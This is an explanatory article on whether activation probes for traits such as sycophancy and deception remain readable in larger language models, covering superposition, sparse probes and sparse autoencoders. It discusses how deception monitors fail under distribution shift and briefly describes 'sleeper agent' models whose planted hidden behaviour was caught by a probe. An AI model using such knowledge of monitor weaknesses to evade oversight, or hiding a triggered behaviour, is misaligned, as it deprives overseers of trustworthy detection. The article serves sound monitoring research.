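# Do Trait Representations Stay Readable as Language Models Grow?

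## Traits, probes and what it means for a representation to be readable

A large language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, while it processes a text. Activations contain a good deal of information that never appears in the model's written output. Researchers search them for traits, which are behavioural dispositions of the model such as deceptiveness, sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) or awareness of being evaluated. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a score for one trait. A developer who trusts a probe can use it to monitor live conversations.

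Much of this research uses small models with public weights. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), for example, presents a method for reading sycophancy and other character traits from activations, and demonstrates it on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models have roughly 7 and 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 also comes in a version with 405 billion. Suppose a probe distinguishes sycophantic replies from honest ones almost without error on the 8-billion-parameter model. The developer of a model fifty times as large has to decide how far that result applies to the larger model. The developer can't just copy the probe across, because the activations of two models have different lengths and different coordinates, as Sadeghi and Becker point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), so entry 17 in one model has no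 relation to entry 17 in the other. The developer must either fit a new probe on the large model or fit an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) that turns one model's activations into the other's.

### Layers, the residual stream and width

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream, and most probes read it. The model is a stack of layers, and every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L, leaving out some rescaling steps, as a plain sum:

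h = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. A is the output of a layer's attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and M is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. A probe attached halfway up the stack therefore reads the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers below it.

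The number of entries in this vector is the width, d, which is several thousand in models of around 10 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Google's Gemma-3-12B has 48, so their layer numbers are not directly comparable. Researchers instead use relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. Layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 both have a relative depth of about 0.44.

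### A sycophancy probe in two dimensions

This invented example uses a model of width 2. In four replies, the model endorses a user's claim that it would otherwise have called false, and in four others it sticks to its judgment. For each reply, an experimenter records the two activations, x and y, at the last token. The experimenter uses these eight points for fitting and the other rows of the table for testing.

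| Data | Sycophantic replies | Other replies | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | (11, 5) (5, 1) (9, 5) (7, 1) | (7, 5) (1, 1) (5, 5) (3, 1) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Held out, same kind | (6, 1) (8, 4) (10, 6) | (2, 2) (5, 4) (9, 7) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| New setting | (2, 9) (6, 6) (10, 2) | (3, 5) (4, 5) (8, 1) | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The simplest readout is a mean-difference vector, which is the average activation with the trait present minus the average with it absent. In the fitting data, the sycophantic replies average (8, 3) and the other replies average (4, 3), so the vector is (4, 0). A reply's score is the dot product of its activations with this vector. For a reply with activations (x, y), the score is 4x, so y has no effect on it.

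AUROC measures how well such scores rank replies. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The held-out row has three replies of each kind, which makes nine pairs. The sycophantic reply scores higher in seven pairs and lower in two, both times against (9, 7), so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

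This happens because x and y tend to rise together within each class, perhaps because some topics raise both, and (9, 7) is an honest reply on such a topic. A linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation vector by a weighted sum of its entries, can correct for this. One way to choose the weights is the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Both classes here have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4, so the multiplication turns (4, 0) into (4, −4). The score is now proportional to x − y, which cancels the shared movement, and the probe gets all nine held-out pairs right.

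Real probes do the same in thousands of dimensions. Most use logistic regression, which finds the same direction under textbook conditions. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains such classifiers for sycophancy on the residual stream, on MLP activations and on attention activations.

The mean difference is still useful. A mean difference derived from a written description of a character trait is called a persona vector. A second model turns the description into system prompts that elicit or suppress the trait, and the experimenter takes the difference between the two average activations (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Steering means adding the vector to the residual stream during a run to change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection with steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion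 parameters. The direction that detected best was never the one that steered best, and directions closer to the mean difference steered better.

The eight invented points don't guarantee that x − y tracks sycophancy rather than, say, a cheerful tone. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), for example, a mean-difference direction meant to capture sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. Steering against it under a neutral prompt also cut the model's agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30%.

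### Sparse, distributed and linear

People often ask whether a few components carry a trait or many do. The answer depends on what counts as a component.

A representation may be a single neuron, which is one entry of an activation vector. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) uses the term "local representation" for the hypothesis that single neurons correspond to interpretable variables. Some neurons fit this hypothesis, but many others have no clear meaning of their own.

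A trait representation may also be a dictionary feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, with its direction and its activation, is a dictionary feature. A trait can be sparse in the sense that only one or two features represent it, yet still be spread over many neurons, because a feature's direction may have a non-zero weight on every neuron. Barez and colleagues state that an SAE is sparse in how few features are active on a given input, while the activation vector itself stays dense.

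A trait representation is linear if one direction, or one weighted sum of neuron activations, is enough to read the trait. A linear representation can still be spread evenly across all neurons, which is about as far from sparse as possible. Suppose a model has a width of 4,096 and the trait direction has the same weight, 1/64, on every neuron. Suppose also that the two classes lie four standard deviations apart along that direction, with equal and independent Gaussian noise in each neuron. A probe along the direction then has an AUROC of 0.998. Any single neuron carries 1/64 of the separation and has an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, but a random half of the neurons together still gives 0.98.

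In the residual stream, the neuron count is partly an artefact of the chosen coordinates. No operation there singles out individual entries, so one can rotate the coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the computation. A suitable rotation puts the direction in the example on a single axis. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes are meaningful, and so is the neuron count.

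Some traits may need several directions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model echoes a false claim, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user, and argues that the two do not form a single functional behaviour. If so, a single "sycophancy direction" mixes the two in proportions that depend on the examples used to find it. Other concepts cannot be represented by a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

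The term "distributed" is also ambiguous. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) finds two ideas in it: composition, which builds a code out of separate features, and superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. A claim that a trait is sparse or distributed therefore needs to specify its unit before anyone can test it at two model sizes.

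### Three levels of readability

The claim that a trait is "in the activations" can have three strengths.

At the first level, the information is present in the activations, meaning that some function of them, however complicated, predicts the trait. This is almost guaranteed for a trait of the reply that is about to begin, because the model's remaining layers produce the reply from those same activations, up to the randomness of sampling. There is no such guarantee for a trait that doesn't show in the output, such as unspoken awareness of a test, though the residual stream holds information about more than the coming words. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists syntactic parse trees and truthfulness among the things that probes have recovered from it.

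Presence is a weak property. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compare a picture with a printout of raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, and nobody can tell from them whether the picture shows a lion. A network's layers behave similarly. No layer can add information about the input that the layer below lacked, and still the deeper layers of their image classifiers gave linear probes better results. (In a language model this limit applies to all the token vectors together, since attention can enrich any one of them from the rest.)

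At the second level, which is what "readable" ordinarily means, a simple readout finds the trait on new data of the same kind. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The feature is then linearly represented if some weighted sum plus an offset predicts it to within a stated error. Linear probes that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained in 2023 on a small model of the board game Othello show why it matters to specify the feature. The probes were 62 to 75% accurate when trained to classify stones as black or white, but reached 99% when the categories were "my stone" and "your stone". A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature.

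Probes also need to be tested on new data, because a linear probe with an offset can fit any labelling of d + 1 points in general position, where d is the width of the activations. With 500 labelled replies and a width in the thousands, a perfect score on the fitting data is no evidence that a trait is readable. More flexible probes make this problem worse, because they can construct an answer that the activations do not hold in any useful form. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with a control probe fitted to random labels.

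At the third level, the same readout still works without refitting under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the data it was fitted on. This fails in the last row of the invented table. The trait is still perfectly readable there, because x + y exceeds 10 for every sycophantic reply and for none of the others, but the old probe scores x − y and falls to 0.56. A researcher who fitted a new probe in the new setting would report success, even though a monitor built in the old setting would be nearly useless.

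Deception probes look near-perfect in published tests but prove fragile when conditions change. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers four explanations: other signals mask a linear code, deception occupies several dimensions, the probe detects only a correlate of deception, or the fitting data were too narrow. Which explanation is right matters for larger models. If the data were too narrow, better data should help at any model size, but a probe that detects a correlate may fail wherever that correlate stops tracking deception. Probe design also matters. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), deception and sycophancy probes limited to a few directions derived from role-played personas transferred better between datasets than probes on raw activations.

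A monitor needs the third level and also a threshold for raising an alarm, because AUROC measures only ranking. In the invented data, a natural threshold is x − y = 3, halfway between the class averages. If a new setting adds 5 to every x, the held-out AUROC stays at 1.00, but the alarm goes off on every reply.

A monitor can work without proof that the model uses the direction the monitor reads. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) separates the question of what a model could use from how much information there is and how easily it can be extracted. Barez and colleagues accept purely correlational probes for detection. Their example is 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A direction computed from generic yes-or-no answers about doing something dangerous identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC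 above 0.99, although the fitting data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. This result meets the third level of readability, at least for a flaw that researchers had planted themselves.

### What else changes with size

Small and large models usually differ in several ways besides size, so a difference in their probe scores may not be due to size alone.

Larger models are wider, so a probe has more weights to fit and the same 500 labelled replies constrain it less. They are also deeper, and choosing the best of eighty layers inflates the probe's score more than choosing the best of thirty, unless the experimenter chooses the layer using separate data.

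Models also differ in their training data, which can directly affect whether they represent a relation linearly. In two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, but none for relations whose members occur together less often, such as company and chief executive. A larger model trained on more text could therefore show cleaner directions because of the extra text rather than its parameter count.

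Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lambert divides it into fine-tuning on instructions, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers also deliberately shape a model's character at this stage, though Lambert says the public literature has hardly explored how. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in the trait itself if they come from different companies, or even from the same company a year apart.

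Instruction following is perhaps the least obvious item. Persona vectors come from prompts that tell a model to show or suppress a trait, so a model that follows these prompts more closely gives a cleaner contrast, whatever the geometry of its representations. Prompts can change the behaviour a great deal. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, one model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one. Capability also changes the labels. If sycophantic agreement means echoing a claim against the answer the model would otherwise give, then a model that knows more facts can do it on more questions, and the same dataset contains different positive examples for models of different sizes.

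Comparing models trained on the same corpus removes differences in data as a confound. The standard example is the Pythia family, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. But the Pythia models still increase in width and depth together, and they have had no post-training to give them an assistant's character.

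## How model width changes the overlap between features

Width is the easiest difference between small and large models to reason about, because we can predict its effect from geometry alone. Two unrelated directions overlap less in a wider residual stream, so a probe for one trait should pick up less of everything else. This matters under superposition, because there would be no overlap to reduce if every feature had its own axis.

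A feature here is any property that a model encodes along a direction, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is wrong". An active feature adds its direction to the residual stream, scaled by its strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review from September 2026, split the score of a linear probe into three parts. For a probe with weights v and a trait with direction w and strength f, the score is

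score = (v · w) f + Σ (v · wⱼ) fⱼ + v · ξ

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference from all the other features, which have directions wⱼ and strengths fⱼ. The last term, ξ, covers whatever the features don't account for. The interference depends on the overlaps v · wⱼ, which are 0 for perpendicular unit vectors and 1 for identical ones.

### Weak and strong superposition in a toy model

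Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how interference changes with width. They adapted a small network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and then takes a random strength between 0 and 2. The network compresses this list and tries to rebuild it:

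h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

The hidden state h has d entries (the paper writes m), far fewer than n, and stands in for the residual stream. Row i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Wh gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to write it. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a slightly negative offset b lets it remove small positive interference too. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x.

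In weak superposition, the network gives directions to roughly the d most frequent features and drops the rest. The error comes from the dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how often those features occur. In strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the error comes from overlaps. Liu and colleagues switched between these regimes by changing weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights. They produced strong superposition by replacing it with a term that pushes every row of W towards length 1. They varied d from 8 to 1,024 with 10,240 features, and the error fell roughly as 1/d under three quite different distributions of feature frequency.

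What a developer should expect of a trait depends on the superposition regime. Under weak superposition, a rare trait may be missing from a narrow model and appear only in a wider one. Under strong superposition, the trait is present at every width, and the reading gets gradually cleaner as width increases.

### Why squared overlap falls as 1/d

Take ν unit vectors in d dimensions, with ν greater than d, and put all their dot products in a ν × ν table. The diagonal entries are 1 and add up to ν. The table has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which also add up to ν, so their squares add up to at least ν²/d. That is also the least that the squared entries of the table can add up to. Subtracting the ν ones on the diagonal and dividing by the remaining ν(ν − 1) entries gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of that minimum:

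largest overlap ≥ √((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1)))

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and the vectors reach it when they are 120° apart. When the number of features ν is much larger than the width d, the bound approaches 1/√d, so it depends almost entirely on the width.

Random directions overlap about as little on average as carefully arranged ones. The squared overlaps of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/d. Arranging the directions carefully can make the overlaps more even, but it can't bring the average squared overlap much below 1/d.

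The trained toy networks came close to this for their more frequent features, which numbered about d²/2. Rarer features had larger overlaps, some of which hardly shrank with width. A trait that seldom comes up in training could have overlaps like these, and the 1/d rule would then underestimate them.

### An example with the widths of Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have widths of 1,152, 2,560, 3,840 and 5,376, respectively. Researchers have compared deception probes across this family, but the following numbers come from geometry alone.

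Suppose a probe reads along a trait's direction and the trait has strength 1 when present. Each text also activates a different random set of 100 other features, each with strength 1 and a random direction. Each feature adds an error with a standard deviation of 1/√d. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the total noise has a standard deviation of √(100/d). The table also gives the false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the expected readings with the trait absent and present.

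| Width | Typical overlap | Noise, 100 active features | False alarms | Active features for noise of 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.029 | 0.29 | 4.5% | 100 |
| 2,560 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.57% | 222 |
| 3,840 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.10% | 333 |
| 5,376 | 0.014 | 0.14 | 0.012% | 467 |

AUROC would barely improve with width, since it is already 0.992 at the smallest width. The improvement is much clearer in the number of false alarms. On a million harmless texts, the probe would raise about 45,000 at the smallest width and about 120 at the largest.

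As the last column shows, this gain disappears if the number of active features grows in proportion to width, because noise depends only on the ratio between them. The largest width is 4.7 times the smallest, so noise returns to its level at the smallest width when 4.7 times as many features are active, or about 467.

### More active features

Larger models may well store more features, but storage alone does little harm here because inactive features add nothing to the score. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, the error grew roughly in proportion to the expected number of active features.

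The number of features active at once probably increases as models grow. A more capable model presumably represents more about the same text, though it's hard to say how much more. A sparse autoencoder gives only an indirect count, because its designer sets or penalises the number of active entries.

Width doesn't determine the number of stored features either, since two networks of equal width can store very different numbers. In one small experiment, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks of width 20 on 100 features, 70 of which had low strength. In the two settings where features were active least often, networks trained normally kept all 100, while those trained on deliberately perturbed inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak ones.

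The error can also be larger than the average suggests. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the errors themselves add up, rather than their squares. At the typical overlaps in the table, 17 such features shift the score by 0.5 at width 1,152, and 37 do so at width 5,376. The number of features needed to cause this shift therefore grows only about 2.2 times when the width grows 4.7 times.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the width needed for linear readouts to stay accurate for every combination of up to k active features grows almost as k². The number of stored features can still be exponential in the width. A suitable nonlinear decoder needs a width that grows only about in proportion to k, but adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't help much.

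Information can therefore remain when a linear probe can no longer recover it. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, but no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either. A poor linear probe score on a larger model wouldn't show that the model had stopped representing the trait.

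### Related features overlap by design

The Gemma example assumes random directions, which is unlikely to hold for traits. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Marine biology and abstract algebra may share dimensions incidentally, because they rarely occur together and sharing saves space. The days of the week may share dimensions structurally, because the model uses the relations between them. More width makes incidental sharing less necessary, but there is no obvious reason it would remove structural sharing.

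Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied overlap between features in a setting where they knew the true features. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The autoencoders gave overlapping directions to words that tend to occur together. The interference between "December" and "Christmas" is therefore useful, because "December" helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas".

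In these networks, words formed clear clusters by meaning at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at 800, as expected from the standard geometric argument, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Weight decay penalises large weights, and shared directions need less weight. Since developers commonly train language models with weight decay too, extra width alone may not separate related features.

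Suppose the direction for sycophancy has an overlap of 0.3 with the direction for a warm tone, at every width. A warm but honest reply then gains 0.3 on the sycophancy score. This gain is about one standard deviation of the random noise at width 1,152 and more than two at width 5,376. Because only the random noise shrinks with width, a false alarm in the larger model is more likely to come from warmth.

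Such overlap can improve a probe's test results. If warm replies in the test data are usually sycophantic, warmth pushes a sycophancy probe's score in the right direction. Prieto and colleagues note that interference no longer aligns with the signal when new data have different correlations. A monitor that relies on the overlap can therefore fail under distribution shift.

A fitted probe can avoid the problem, because it doesn't have to point along the trait's own direction. Garg and colleagues show that a probe for one feature needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, even if those directions overlap with that feature's own. The x − y probe in the invented sycophancy example worked this way. But the fitting data must contain both warm honest replies and cold sycophantic ones, or the probe can't separate warmth from sycophancy.

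Fitting helps much less when interference is spread evenly. For evenly spread directions and independent features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best separately chosen linear readout cuts the reconstruction error by a factor of n/d. But this readout is just the original one scaled down, so a probe using it would rank every reply exactly as before.

### Subtypes and labelled examples

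The geometric argument also assumes that a trait has one direction at every model size. A larger model might have separate directions for, say, agreeing with false claims, praising bad work and giving way under pressure. Suppose a trait splits into s equally common subtypes with perpendicular directions, and each reply shows one of them at strength 1. A unit probe along their average would then measure a signal of only 1/√s. With five subtypes the signal is 0.45, low enough to cancel the whole advantage of the largest Gemma width over the smallest. Separate probes would recover the signal if the experimenter knows about the subtypes.

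A general direction may remain alongside the specific ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 dictionary entries on the activations of two text-embedding models. Some broad features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then reappeared in still larger dictionaries together with their narrower versions. The experiment varied the size of the dictionary rather than the model, so it offers only suggestive evidence about model width.

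Finally, a probe on a wider model has more weights to fit, which can make it less accurate when labelled data is limited. A perfect probe would reach the same AUROC, 0.992, at the smallest Gemma width with 100 active features and at the largest with 467. If an experimenter instead estimates a mean-difference vector from 250 replies with the trait and 250 without, and the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, the AUROC on new replies drops to about 0.96 at the smallest width and 0.87 at the largest. The probe at the largest width would need about 2,300 labelled replies instead of 500 to match the one at the smallest, an increase in proportion to the width.

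Added dimensions are harmful only when they bring more noise without more separation. If the larger model still had only 100 active features, the same 500 replies would give an AUROC above 0.999, because the better separation would outweigh the sampling error.

Probes that correct for correlated noise need even more data. The covariance matrix behind the Fisher discriminant has about 660,000 distinct entries at width 1,152 and 14.5 million at 5,376. Five hundred replies are too few to determine the matrix at either width, so the experimenter has to regularise. A common way is to add a constant to every variance, which pulls the probe towards the plain mean difference. Another is to fit the probe using only a few chosen directions, as with the persona-coordinate probes.

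### Measurements in real models

Liu and colleagues looked for the 1/d pattern in four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the matrix as the feature's direction. All the rows had non-zero length even though there were far more tokens than dimensions, which they took as evidence of strong superposition.

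The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d. The data are noisy, and the researchers did not fit a line to them. They did fit the models' prediction loss, and the part of it that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's −1.

This second result is weaker evidence for the geometry than it looks. Depth grows along with width in these families, so a fit against width also includes any effect of the extra layers. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how loss depends on depth. They also cite another toy model that predicts the same 1/d law from parameters averaging out noise, although that model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

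Shi and colleagues object that measurements at the output head do not identify the mechanism throughout the network. The analysis left out the intermediate layers, where most trait probes read. Tokens are also unusually convenient features to study, because the vocabulary lists all of them and the head stores a direction for each. Nobody has such a list for the features that might interfere with a sycophancy probe halfway through the network.

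Even if the geometry holds in every layer, overlaps shrink slowly as models grow, because width increases much more slowly than parameter count. Across the four families, parameter count rises roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.5 times as wide and has typical overlaps about 37% smaller. Liu and colleagues also note that between 70 and 700 billion parameters, developers seem to have increased mainly depth. The largest models may therefore benefit much less than you would expect from their parameter counts.

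## Neurons and dictionary features in larger models

The overlap calculations assumed a probe that can put weight on every entry of the residual stream. A sparse readout uses only one or a few units. It is easier to inspect, because a developer can look up the texts that activate each unit most strongly. It also avoids much of the interference if those units represent the trait and little else. The units can be neurons, which every model has, or dictionary features, which require training a sparse autoencoder first.

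### Probes limited to k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how few neurons are enough to read a feature, and whether that number changes with model size. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k non-zero weights. They applied the probes to neurons in the MLP blocks rather than to the residual stream, because single axes can be meaningful in the MLP blocks.

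Testing every set of k neurons is impractical because one layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 MLP neurons, which form about 134 million pairs alone. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They fitted a probe to those neurons, discarded the ones with the smallest weights and fitted again, going from k = 256 down to k = 1. For small k, they also ran a slower algorithm that provably finds the best subset of the neurons kept in the first step. They scored the probes on held-out data by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe identifies).

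If a probe still works at k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. If it works only at larger k, the feature may be in superposition. For example, three early-layer neurons in one model all responded to "social security" and also to many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations. The probe may also need several neurons because the feature is a combination of simpler ones. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer.

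The experiments covered more than 100 features in ten categories and seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Representations became sparser with size on average, but the trend varied a lot between features. Larger models used fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people, and some features had a dedicated neuron only in models that were large enough. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some very simple text features were sparsest in the smallest models, which Gurnee and colleagues attributed to splitting. A small model might have one neuron for capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting in online posts. A single-neuron probe for capitals would then perform worse on the larger model, even though that model represents them in more detail.

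Part of the average trend may come from larger models having more neurons to choose from. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, and the published curves use the best layer of each model. A single neuron also seems to matter less in a larger model. Setting a neuron for French to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French text by 8%, but the largest model's by only 0.2%. Presumably other neurons in the large model carry much of the same information.

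None of the ten categories was a behavioural trait. The closest were context features such as "this text is in French", which apply to a whole passage much as sycophancy can apply to a whole reply. Many of these had a seemingly dedicated neuron, usually in the middle layers. But a neuron can score well on a feature and still respond to other things. One neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much.

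Later work on a much larger model gives little reason to expect one neuron per trait. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They compared a random sample of the dictionary features with every neuron in the preceding layers. The reissued *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that 82% of these features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron. The neurons were also harder to interpret than the features, and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. The sample wasn't limited to traits, so a few traits could still have a neuron of their own.

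### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector x and turns it into a list z of n numbers, one for each dictionary entry. The dictionary is much larger than the width, often by a factor of ten or far more. In the basic version, the computation is

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc scores the vector against each entry, after subtracting an offset b. A second offset c and the ReLU function set low scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, a rebuilt version of x. Training minimises

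‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that only a few entries are active on any token, and λ balances the two terms. Training doesn't specify which features to find, so a researcher labels the entries afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate them most.

The penalty has the side effect of shrinking all the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero. The designer then chooses the number of active entries directly. (This k counts dictionary entries, not neurons.)

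In a small invented example, a model of width 2 has a dictionary with three directions: (0, 1) for agreeing with the user, (1, 0) for medical topics, and (0.6, 0.8) for agreeing with a medical claim. The encoder uses the same directions, all offsets are zero, and k is 1. A reply with activations (3, 4.2) gets scores of 4.2, 3 and 5.16, in that order. TopK keeps only the 5.16 for agreeing with a medical claim. The rebuilt vector is 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13), and the squared error is about 0.05% of the original vector's squared length.

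The reconstruction is excellent, but the entry for agreement is exactly zero on a reply that agrees with the user. A linear probe along (0, 1) would still give 4.2.

### The price of a larger dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-4, with up to 16 million entries. They measured the squared error relative to the error of always guessing the average activation, and fitted it with a formula in the number of entries n and the number of active entries k:

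L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. At a fixed k, the first term is a power of n with exponent β_n + γ log k, which is −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128. The second term doesn't depend on n, so it stays the same however large the dictionary gets.

The next table gives the errors that follow from these values.

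| Dictionary entries | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Halving the part of the error that depends on n takes about 70 times as many entries at k = 32, and about 23 times as many at k = 128. The number of tokens needed for training to converge also grows with n, roughly as n to the power 0.65 for GPT-4. Going from 1 million to 16 million entries therefore takes about six times as many tokens and, because each token also takes more computation, nearly a hundred times the total computation.

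Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k held at 32, larger subject models (the models whose activations the dictionary rebuilds) needed more entries to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error. If the exponent went from −0.16 to a hypothetical −0.12, halving the reducible error would take more than 300 times as many entries instead of about 70. A developer who moves to a larger model with the same dictionary size should expect a poorer reconstruction, and making up the loss takes more and more entries.

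The fixed k may explain part of this. If a larger model has more active features on each token, 32 entries describe a smaller share of them. The experiment doesn't show how the comparison would look if k grew with the model.

Reconstruction error is also only a rough guide to whether a dictionary has an entry for a trait. The error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and a trait may account for very little of that variation. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still lack an entry for sycophancy. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-entry autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. A dictionary with that much error could still have a good entry for sycophancy.

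Gao and colleagues therefore also tested for known features directly. For each of 61 classification datasets, such as sentiment or the language of a text, they found the single dictionary entry that best predicted the label. On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally gave better predictions. On GPT-4, the best dictionary entries predicted labels better than the best single entries of the residual stream, but they call this measure quite noisy. They trained with a context of only 64 tokens, which they suspect is too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. That could be a problem for a trait such as deception, which may depend on something the user said a page earlier.

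### How a dictionary can miss a trait

The simplest failure is that the dictionary has no entry for the trait. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million entries. Whether a concept gets an entry depends strongly on how often it occurs, which they checked with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the rule of thumb that a dictionary with N live entries is more likely than not to include a concept that occurs at least about once every N tokens. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

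A dictionary can have far fewer live entries than total entries, because many are dead, meaning they never activate after training. The dead shares were 2%, 35% and 65% in the three Claude dictionaries, which had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. If 65% stayed dead, a dictionary would need nearly 3 billion entries to have a billion live ones. Better training greatly reduces the dead share, which was only 7% in the largest GPT-4 dictionary.

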